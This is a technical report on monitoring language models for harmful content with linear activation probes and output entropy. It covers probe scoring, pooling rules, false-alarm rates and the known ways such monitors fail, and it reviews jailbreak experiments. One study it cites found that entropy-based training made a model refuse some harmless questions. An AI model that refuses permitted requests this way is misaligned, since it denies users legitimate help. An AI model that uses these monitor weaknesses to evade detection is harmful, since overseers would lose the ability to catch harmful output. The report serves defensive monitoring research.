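# Linear probes and output entropy as detectors of risky content in language models

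## The two signals and how a detector is scored

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of that text can do harm, such as instructions for an attack, somebody's home address, or the wrong dose for a medicine. Developers often screen for harmful text with a guard model, a separate language model that classifies the conversation as safe or unsafe, but running a second model requires extra computation on every exchange.

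Two signals that need less computation come from the model that is already writing the text. To produce each token, the model computes vectors of numbers called activations, and a small trained classifier called a linear probe can score them for signs of risk. The model also assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and entropy measures how widely it spreads that probability. Google DeepMind has already deployed probes in Gemini. How informative either signal is depends on where in the model it arises and what kind of risk the developer wants to catch.

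### One token through a transformer

Take the prefix "The capital of France is". A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first turns each token of the prefix into a vector of *d* numbers; *d* is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a running sum. Each layer reads the vector and adds two contributions to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

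h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "is" can carry information about "France". The feed-forward update works on one position at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

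After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model then samples one token, say "Paris", appends it to the prefix, and repeats the process.

A probe uses activations from a layer partway through the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Entropy is computed from the model's output probabilities, just before sampling. The final activation determines those probabilities, so the two signals are not independent. A probe can also score the user's prompt before the model starts to answer.

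Researchers usually probe the residual stream. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) compared this with probing the output of the attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mean test accuracy was 0.89 for the residual stream and 0.90 for attention output, but fell to 0.60 and 0.65 on data unlike the training set.

### Next-token entropy

Entropy condenses the whole list of probabilities into one number:

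H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose four tokens share almost all the probability. If "Paris" has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the term for "Paris" is 0.97 × 0.044, or 0.043, and each of the others adds 0.01 × 6.64, or 0.066. The total is about 0.24 bits. If all four tokens have 0.25, each term is 0.25 × 2 and the entropy is 2 bits, the same uncertainty as two fair coin tosses. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it cannot exceed about 16.6 bits.

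Entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token sampled from it, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. In the 0.97 case, sampling will occasionally draw one of the unlikely tokens. That token has a surprise of 6.64 bits, but the entropy at its position is still 0.24 bits. Entropy also depends on the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. In the same example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 flattens the distribution to roughly 0.77 for the likely token and 0.08 for each of the other three. The entropy rises from 0.24 to 1.15 bits, although the model has not changed. Entropies are therefore comparable only when they are computed at the same temperature.

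Most positions have very little entropy. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, generated on competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Entropy was high on words such as "however" and "suppose", which open a new line of reasoning, and low on word endings and fragments of formulas. If other kinds of text follow this pattern, much of the variation in entropy reflects grammar and the turns of an argument, whatever the subject.

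Outsiders may not see the full distribution. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so an entropy computed from them is probably slightly too low.

Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several complete answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups. A model that starts its answer sometimes with "Paris", sometimes with "It" and sometimes with "The" has high next-token entropy at the first word, but its semantic entropy is zero if every answer names Paris. If ten answers split evenly between Paris and Lyon, the semantic entropy is 1 bit. Calculating it from ten answers requires ten generations and a way to judge which answers agree, whereas next-token entropy requires only the one answer the model was already producing.

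### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with image classifiers and fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings at many places without influencing the model.

In a language model the probe turns an activation h into a score:

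σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of *d* weights, one for each entry of the activation h. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, b is an offset, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total, w·h + b, to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that an activation can therefore move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score.

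To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled harmful and harmless texts through the language model, stores the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct label. The language model stays fixed. A simpler method, which needs no optimisation, sets w to the average activation of the harmful examples minus that of the harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tried both methods with 100 examples per class. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts.

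Output entropy can be computed without labeled data, but without labels it can't be tailored to a particular harm. A linear probe is trained to detect whatever its labels mark.

### From token scores to a verdict

A probe scores single activations, but a moderator needs one verdict per text, so pooling combines many token positions into one score. A threshold then turns that score into a decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines the detector this way, and the system can intervene instead of continuing to generate if the pooled score exceeds the threshold.

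The choice of rule matters most in long texts. For example, a 2,000-token prompt might contain 20 consecutive tokens that carry a harmful instruction and score 0.95 each, while the rest score 0.05. A harmless prompt of the same length might contain one stray token that scores 0.95.

| Pooling rule | Harmful passage of 20 tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 0.059 | 0.050 |
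| Maximum score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maximum of a moving average | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The mean nearly hides the harmful passage, and the maximum doesn't distinguish it from a stray high score on a single token. Cunningham and colleagues used the moving average in the last row, which gives equal weight to each new token score and the running value, then takes the highest result as the score of the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also smooths token scores so that only a run of suspicious tokens raises an alarm. Other detectors score only the last token or learn how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention pooling, in which a trained vector rates each token, a softmax turns the ratings into weights, and the probe classifies the weighted average of the activations.

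No pooling rule is best on every task. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling did almost as well as attention pooling at recognising high-stakes conversations. Using only the last token did consistently badly, which they attributed to the stakes depending on every part of the exchange. On attempts to extract information about biological weapons, many of them disguised, Cunningham and colleagues found that the mean probe did worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier they tested. Using entropy on whole texts requires the same choice of rule, because entropy is also computed for each token.

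Training has a related problem because each label describes a whole text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives every token the label of its completion, so even "the" in a harmful answer is labelled harmful. When harmful and harmless texts share an opening, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses this with a loss that gives the most weight to positions where the probe is most confident of harm.

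### Four targets under one name

Studies of "harmful content" may have measured any of four things. One is whether the request is harmful, which depends only on the prompt. XSTest, the set of 450 prompts on which Tsatsos trained probes, contrasts "How can I kill a person?" with "How can I kill a Python process?" It labels each prompt by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse it, regardless of how any model replied.

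Whether a response is harmful depends on what the model wrote. When a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the request was harmful but the response was not, so an alarm would be correct for a detector of harmful requests and false for a detector of harmful responses. Kramár and colleagues monitor only inputs, whereas *Constitutional Classifiers++* trains its probes on outputs. Zhao and colleagues, cited by Llorente-Saguer, found that models encode harmfulness and refusal as separable signals at different token positions. A probe trained on prompts that the model refuses could therefore detect refusal when its maker believes it detects harm.

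Sensitive output is private or memorised text, such as a phone number, a medical record, or a page of a novel from the training data. Its wording is often harmless in itself; a street address, for example, looks much the same whether it belongs to a museum or to a person in hiding.

A false statement can sound polite and harmless, and it can answer an ordinary question. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes for harassment, violence and wrong factual answers on activations from one snapshot of ChatGPT-4o. They could use the same method for all three, but the factual answers needed separate labels. Experts had labelled the passages for harassment and violence by hand, and a language model given the answer key marked the factual answers right or wrong.

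A detector that works for one target is likely to fail for another, because the labels apply to different texts and the evidence may be in the prompt for one target and in the reply for another. Entropy is plausibly linked to falsehood, since a model with no firm basis for a date may spread its probability over several dates, but a model can also produce a memorised phone number with almost no entropy. Even targets that sound similar may differ. For example, the "high-stakes" label used by McKenzie and colleagues covers a patient asking for medical advice, which is not a harmful request.

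### Ranking, false alarms and calibration

Papers most often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a random risky example higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If three risky texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the risky text scores higher in eight of the nine risky-safe pairs. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

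This figure averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate better reflects how detectors are used in practice. It is the share of risky texts a detector catches when its threshold lets only, say, 1% of safe texts raise an alarm. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many risky texts at that threshold. In Llorente-Saguer's tests on harmful requests, the better probe averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives. The difference-of-means probe had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught 70.6%. A publicly available guard model with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught 30%.

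Results at a single operating point are noisy, however, because if the test has 500 safe examples, only five of them determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a version of AUROC on a logarithmic scale that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

Low false-positive rates matter because harmful texts are rare. The table below is based on 100,000 texts, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector that always catches 80% of the harmful ones. The one-in-1,000 rate is an illustrative assumption; Cunningham and colleagues assume only that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic.

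| Share of texts that are harmful | False-positive rate | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test set) | 5% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, a detector that looks excellent on a balanced test set produces about 62 false alarms for every harmful text it catches. The table also overstates the detector's performance, since in practice a stricter threshold catches fewer harmful texts. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for their best language-model monitor. They concluded that neither was sufficient on its own where a false alarm directly affects users, but that a probe could be a first filter that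 passes suspicious cases to a check that needs more compute.

A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are risky. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the texts are ranked, and halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. Training on balanced data makes calibration worse when harmful texts are rare in use. A score of 0.9 that is accurate when half the texts are harmful corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9% when one in 1,000 is. McKenzie and colleagues noted that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so they chose the uncertain cases by distance from the median score rather than from 0.5.

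A threshold set on one test set can fail on another, even when both have the same target. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and applied it to toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. It caught only 19% to 34% of them, depending on the model, because the probes gave the new prompts lower scores.

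## What each signal can contain in principle

The final activation at a token position, which the model rescales before calculating the logits, is enough to determine the next-token entropy there. At a fixed temperature nothing else from the conversation enters the calculation, so the steps form a chain:

text → final activation → probabilities → entropy

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, covers any such chain. Let Y be a label, such as harmful or harmless, and let the mutual information I(Y; X) be the number of bits by which a signal X reduces uncertainty about Y. Then

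I(Y; entropy) ≤ I(Y; probabilities) ≤ I(Y; final activation)

A detector that reads the activation can calculate the entropy from it and then apply any rule that could be applied to the entropy. The best possible detector that reads the activation therefore does at least as well as the best possible detector that reads the entropy, whatever the label. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) applies the same reasoning to models that must answer YES or NO. The final activation determines the margin (the logit for YES minus the logit for NO), and the margin determines the answer, so the best possible prediction from the answer is no better than the best from the margin, which is no better than the best from the activation.

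Most of the information is lost at the last step, when the probability distribution is reduced to a single entropy value. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 entries in its activation, so unless the output matrix is degenerate, the probabilities completely determine the rescaled activation. Full distributions are informative in practice too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues, who trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts approximately from next-token probabilities, which would be impossible from a single entropy value.

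### How many continuations, not which ones

The entropy formula uses the probabilities but not the tokens they belong to. If a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.97 and "lethal" 0.01, swapping the two leaves the entropy unchanged. Two raised to the power of the entropy is the effective number of equally likely next tokens, so 2 bits correspond to four options and 0.24 bits to about 1.2. That count is all entropy measures, and both harmful and harmless text can have a high or a low one:

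| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (low entropy) | The next digit of pi | The next digit of a private phone number the model has memorised |
| Uncertain (high entropy) | The first word of a bedtime story | The first word of a threatening letter |

A detector that flags low entropy will flag both entries in the top row, and one that flags high entropy will flag both in the bottom row. Entropy can predict harm only where harm and uncertainty are correlated, and that correlation can be positive for one kind of harm and negative for another.

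When a model must answer YES or NO, entropy over the two answers depends on the size of the margin between them but not on its sign, so a YES and a NO given with equal confidence have the same entropy. Villuri and colleagues asked models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, but its margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Because every margin was positive, entropy would rank the conclusions just as well. In Qwen3-4B, the margin ranked the conclusions even better, with an AUROC of 0.979, but only 46.5% of the margins were positive, so entropy would mix confident acceptances with confident rejections.

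### Why entropy can still do better than a linear probe

The data-processing inequality applies to the best possible detector for each signal, but a linear probe is much more limited because it only computes a weighted sum of the activation's components. Entropy is a non-linear function of the activation, so a linear probe may be unable to reproduce it.

Suppose an activation has a single entry, equal to the difference between the logits of two possible output tokens. At 4 or −4, one token has a probability of 0.98 and the output entropy is 0.13 bits. At 0, the entropy is 1 bit. If the model's false answers all lie at 0 and its true answers are split evenly between 4 and −4, a threshold on entropy separates the two groups perfectly. Any linear score places the false answers above half of the true ones and below the other half, so its AUROC is 0.5. A real activation has thousands of entries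 and may well contain a direction that separates true answers from false ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

Limited training data can also keep a probe from using all the information in the activations. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 parameters to fit, whereas entropy has none, apart from the threshold that both need. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech, either from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, or from fixed word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. In theory the activations can't be less informative, because they also identify the word. But in Turkish the classifier on BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the one on word vectors left 0.23. The word vectors also did better in several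 other languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set.

What a vector contains also depends on its layer. After layer 31 of 80, for example, the model still adds information from earlier positions, so a single vector from that layer is not enough to calculate the output or its entropy. Before the first layer, the vector holds little more than the current token. When Villuri and colleagues probed the last token of the prompt at that point, they got an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

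An experiment in which entropy beats a probe would therefore be consistent with the theorem. It would mean that the probe failed to use information that the final activation contains.

### Entropy and surprise inside the model

A probe would not have to calculate entropy if the model already represented it in a readable form. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a representation in Llama-3.1-70B. They sorted activations at layer 21 of 80 by the entropy of the upcoming token, averaged the activations in each group, and repeated this for the surprise of the token the model had just read. In both cases the averages lay in order along a curve. Activations about a quarter of the way through the model therefore vary with how uncertain the output will be, but the averages don't show how accurately a probe could read the entropy from a single activation.

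The location of the curve also depends on who wrote the text. The directions for the base model (the version before instruction training) reading web text were almost at right angles to those for the instruction-tuned model reading its own replies. The angle was nearly as large when Asvin G. and Lindsey used one model and one chat format and changed only whether the model read its own replies or another model's. A probe trained to read entropy from text the model didn't write would probably do badly on the model's own output, which is what a moderator needs to monitor.

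They then tested whether the model uses these representations by steering, or pushing activations towards one of the averages and measuring the effect on the output. Steering across the full 1.3-bit range of entropy averages changed output entropy by less than 0.1 bits. Steering towards high-surprise averages raised output entropy by an amount comparable to that range. So the model's representation of surprise seems to affect its output, while its representation of entropy can be read from the activations but seems to have little effect. The two tests used different layers and steering strengths, and at most ten contexts per condition, so the contrast is suggestive rather than precise.

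A simpler experiment supports the role of surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey added one token, sometimes likely and sometimes unlikely, to a fixed context and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The change in entropy increased roughly linearly with the token's surprise minus the entropy at its position. In chats, entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

A model is more confident when it continues its own text, which complicates the use of entropy as a detector. On answers to the same 20 prompts, each of five large instruction-tuned models had its lowest average entropy on the answers it had written. The gap was between 0.14 and 0.58 bits in models of around 70 billion parameters and almost absent in models of around two billion. A threshold set on another model's transcripts could therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated to harm. The same effect might occasionally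 be useful. Some attackers write the opening of a model's reply so that the model continues in the same vein, and Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the model's sensitivity to such openings could support a defence.

Their last experiment shows that activations carried information that entropy did not. Llama-3.1-70B can often report whether somebody else wrote the start of its answer. They reversed these reports by replacing the stored attention data for the user's message with data from a different prompt, such as one that named a particular food instead of asking for any food. The report stayed the same when they kept only the part of this replacement that lay along the entropy and surprise directions, and the remaining part reproduced the full effect. The information that decided the report was therefore entirely outside the directions that tracked uncertainty, although the prompts covered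 only a few harmless topics.

### What the model adds to the text

The text and the model's weights determine every activation, apart from rounding differences, so an activation can't contain any fact that is in neither of them. Pimentel and colleagues used this to prove that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. The same argument implies that a perfect text classifier, with unlimited data and computing power, would do at least as well as any probe.

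But mutual information is a poor guide to which signal is useful. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of assigning a unique integer to every sentence. The integers preserve all the mutual information, since each one identifies its sentence, but they would be a poor basis for detecting harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that BERT's activations are much more useful than the raw sentence to an observer who has to learn from limited data, although both contain the same information.

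Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure this difference. They start from a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use, and define

usable information = H(Y without X) − H(Y given X)

Each H is the lowest average surprise about the label that any predictor in V can achieve. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the result is the most information about the label that a linear probe could get from the signal.

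Suppose half the texts are harmful, so a predictor with no access to the text has an average surprisal of 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on word counts always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, its average surprisal is 0.74 bits and the usable information is 0.26 bits. If the best linear probe on activations always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the usable information is 0.85 bits. The model's processing has added almost 0.6 bits of usable information without any new facts about the text.

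Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to explain how processing can add usable information. An intercepted message contains the sender's full plans, but a reader with limited computing power can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Decryption greatly increases the usable information without adding mutual information. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for usable information, which is the formal reason a linear probe can perform worse than output entropy.

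A language model's layers can add information to the activations that the text doesn't state. For example, a user might ask how to brew tea from an obscure plant. Nothing in the wording suggests danger, and a text classifier trained on a few thousand examples may never have seen the plant's name. If the language model learned during training that the plant is poisonous, its layers can add that fact to the activation, where a probe can detect it. A probe's advantage over a text classifier comes from this kind of stored knowledge and computation.

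Villuri and colleagues probed Qwen3-0.6B layer by layer to see where it distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. The probes' AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4, but 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 onwards. Measuring the overlap in wording between premises and conclusion gave 0.759. Probes still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, so part of the score came from judging whether the conclusion was plausible. When the false conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, removing the premises reduced the score from 0.915 to 0.592, so in those cases the model had mostly been comparing the conclusion with the premises.

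In theory, a single activation can preserve all of the text in the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final activation at the last token, assuming smooth components and random initial weights. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two activations that matched. They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is right about information in the prompt, but the proof doesn't cover facts that were never there. The proof also concerns mutual information, which includes differences far too small or tangled for a linear probe to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that only one input matches the activations but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

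Earlier text becomes harder to read from a model's later activations as a conversation grows. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) appended the same human-written passage to two different prompts and measured how far apart the activations remained. In trained models the difference shrank roughly as t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, while the variation due to the passage stayed about constant. With an exponent of 0.6, the difference at token 1,024 is about 8% of its size at token 16. A probe on one late token may therefore miss a harmful request that was easy to detect at the end of the prompt. The problem is probably smaller in real replies, which usually reveal what the user asked for.

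### Four ways the deciding information can be missing

The fact that makes an output harmful may be in neither the model's weights nor the text, as with a drug interaction that doctors discovered after the model was trained. The model can recommend the combination fluently, and a probe can only guess from associations, such as whether the drugs resemble others that interact. Entropy may give some warning if the model is unsure, but the model can also be confident when it is wrong. More labelled examples of the same kind will not help the probe much. The developer has to supply the missing fact, by further training or by adding a document to the conversation.

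In other cases the weights store the fact, or the text implies it, but the model has not recalled it or worked it out at the token the probe reads. Villuri and colleagues tested this with an ant that moves around a grid, where the list of moves in the text determines the ant's final position. When Qwen3-0.6B had to check that position after two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704. After four to six moves it scored 0.581, not much better than guessing. Reading another token or layer may help in such cases, as may letting the model reason longer before it answers.

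The model may also have computed everything necessary in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask for a medical record, and a request is harmful only if the record belongs to the other person. One entry of the activation is 1 when Ana asks and −1 when Ben asks, and another is 1 for Ana's record and −1 for Ben's. Together, the two entries determine whether a request is harmful, but no weighted sum of them has an AUROC above 0.5, because harm depends on whether they match. A non-linear classifier could learn this rule. A linear probe would also succeed on a later layer if that layer represented whether the requester owns the record as a separate direction.

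Finally, harm can depend on facts outside the conversation. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question about a lock, the model computes the same activations and the same entropy for both. If 30% of the people who send that exact text intend a burglary, a detector of either kind can do no better than give every copy a score of 0.3. A larger model would not change this limit, but information about the account or the setting might.

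A poor AUROC alone is not enough to tell these causes apart. Villuri and colleagues describe the ant's longer paths as absence, but they define absence as finding nothing a linear probe can decode. The model might therefore still have held the answer in another form.

### A high AUROC with facts missing

Missing information can be hard to notice in a summary metric. Suppose wording alone is enough to classify 60% of harmful cases and 60% of harmless ones, and the remaining cases can't be told apart. The best detector scores the clearly harmful cases 1, the clearly harmless ones 0, and the rest 0.5.

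The detector ranks a random harmful-harmless pair correctly unless both texts come from the indistinguishable group, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of pairs. Those pairs are ties, and each counts as half correct. The AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.16/2 = 0.92, which many readers would take as a sign of an excellent detector.

It can catch only 60% of the harmful texts without raising false alarms. To catch more, a moderator has to flag texts from the indistinguishable group at random, and each additional percentage point of harmful texts caught raises the false-positive rate by one point. For comparison, the last column below shows a detector with the same AUROC whose scores for harmful and harmless texts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

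| False-positive rate | Harmful texts caught when wording settles 60% | Harmful texts caught with overlapping bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 10% | 70% | 76% |
| 20% | 80% | 87% |

In a set of 100,000 texts, 100 of them harmful, the detector that relies on wording finds 60 of the harmful texts with no false alarms. Finding the next 20 produces about 20,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 for each additional harmful text. If the remaining harmful texts are identical to harmless ones, adding entropy to the detector doesn't help, because identical texts have the same entropy.

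## Output entropy tested on harmful and sensitive content

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, tested four safety-trained models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get an answer that safety training should prevent. They averaged the next-token entropy over each response. In all four models, harmful responses had a higher mean entropy than safe refusals.

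| Model | Safe refusals | Harmful responses | Gap | Accuracy of the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 74% |

The last column is calculated from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic that Shen and colleagues report for each model. This statistic is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of harmful responses above the threshold and the share of refusals above it. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.569, so when the two classes are equally common, the best threshold classifies (1 + 0.569)/2, or 78%, of responses correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the models, even the best threshold misclassifies between a fifth and a third of responses.

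### Refusals are formulaic

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, which teaches a model a small set of refusal templates. Once the model starts a template, almost every later token is predictable. For example, if a model chooses among four equally likely 20-token refusals and that choice fixes every token, the response has 2 bits of entropy, or an average of 0.1 bits per token. An answer to a real question involves choices at many positions, such as which step to give first and how to word it. When Shen and colleagues sorted tokens by function, words that name a risk had the lowest entropy and words that signal willingness to help had the highest.

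They also suggest that jailbreaks raise entropy by creating a conflict between the model's trained refusals and unfamiliar harmful text. If this is right, a harmful set of instructions should have more entropy than a harmless one, whereas the two should have about the same entropy if refusals are simply formulaic. Comparing refusals with harmful answers can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the gap in the table.

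A monitor can usually identify a refusal from its text, so the difficult task is to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Suppose that 100,000 responses include 100 harmful answers, 900 refusals and 99,000 harmless answers, and that an entropy threshold flags 80% of the harmful answers and 23% of the refusals, roughly the separation in Llama-3.1-8B. If harmless answers have the same spread of entropies as harmful ones, the threshold also flags 79,200 harmless answers. Only 0.1% of the flagged responses are then harmful, the same share as random flagging would give.

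Shen and colleagues then used entropy as a training reward. For each prompt the model wrote several responses, and reinforcement learning favoured those with less entropy than the group's average. No human or other model labelled anything as safe. Averaged over 20 jailbreak methods, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 84.3% of attacks before training and 99.1% afterwards. Rewarding high entropy instead reduced the figure to 72.1%, while random rewards barely changed it (85.2%). Refusing a harmful prompt does seem to produce lower entropy than complying with it.

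But as training continued, the model also began to refuse some harmless questions, and Shen and colleagues warn against minimising entropy too far. This fits the formulaic explanation, because a stock refusal gets the reward whether or not the question was harmful.

### Entropy across the prompt and the layers

Averaging entropy over a text discards the order in which it rises and falls. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, kept the order and measured entropy at eight depths in the model, over the user's prompt rather than the response. To get a distribution from an intermediate layer, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the layer's activation by the output matrix as if it were the final activation. The logit lens requires the same access to the model as a probe.

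Two of the three models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, were base models that had not been trained to refuse, so stock refusals are unlikely to explain the results.

They summarised each prompt with static features, such as the mean or maximum entropy, which do not depend on token order, and trend features, which describe whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt. If the entropies at four tokens are 5, 4, 4.5 and 2, two of the three steps go down, so the feature they call monotonicity is 0.67 for the downward direction. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions, not only neighbours. Five pairs fall and one rises, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

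The harmful prompts came from three benchmarks, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless ones came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chats, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. The first four rows of the table show the AUROC averaged over the six pairings of a harmful source with a harmless one. The last row is for harmless prompts from JailbreakBench instead, which are worded more like harmful requests.

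| Feature and layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, about 69% depth | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, about 69% depth | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Mean entropy, about 69% depth | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Mean entropy, last layer | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
| Monotonicity, about 69% depth, JailbreakBench harmless prompts | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that static averages carry little signal and that trends at intermediate layers carry more. Their figures at 69% depth mostly support this, but at the last layer, plain mean entropy reaches 0.91 to 0.92 on Llama and Qwen, close to the best trend feature. The last-layer figures come from an appendix that seems to score each feature in whichever direction works better, since none of its values is below 0.5, even where the main text gives 0.458. Scoring this way inflates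 the scores of weak features, but it can't raise an uninformative one to 0.91. Output entropy therefore separated the classes well on these prompts in two of the three models.

The reason is less clear. Entropy tends to be high at the start of a text, where the model has little context, and to fall as the text continues. If one collection has shorter prompts than another, their average entropy will differ whatever the prompts are about. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length and tokenisation affect entropy, and they leave a comparison with length, topic and vocabulary to future work.

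### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Changing the harmless prompts reduced the AUROC of monotonicity from 0.941 to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen. The JailbreakBench prompts include "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste", a reasonable request on a topic that also occurs in harmful requests. On Llama, that prompt had a τ of −0.667, a strong downward trend that counts as a sign of harm under this method.

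Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two classes. But overlap alone would bring the AUROC to 0.5, because the score would order harmful and harmless prompts at random. An AUROC of 0.35 means that the harmless prompt gets the more suspicious score in 65% of pairs. Llama's AUROC against StrongREJECT was 0.09, so the score separated those two collections very well but in the wrong order, with the harmless prompt scored as more suspicious in 91% of pairs.

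Reversing the sign would turn 0.09 into 0.91, but it would also turn 0.941 on ordinary chats into 0.059, so no single direction works for both kinds of harmless prompt. Harmful requests lie between ordinary chats and the JailbreakBench prompts on this scale. The trend probably reflects how the prompts are written, such as their length or phrasing, which happens to differ across the benchmarks.

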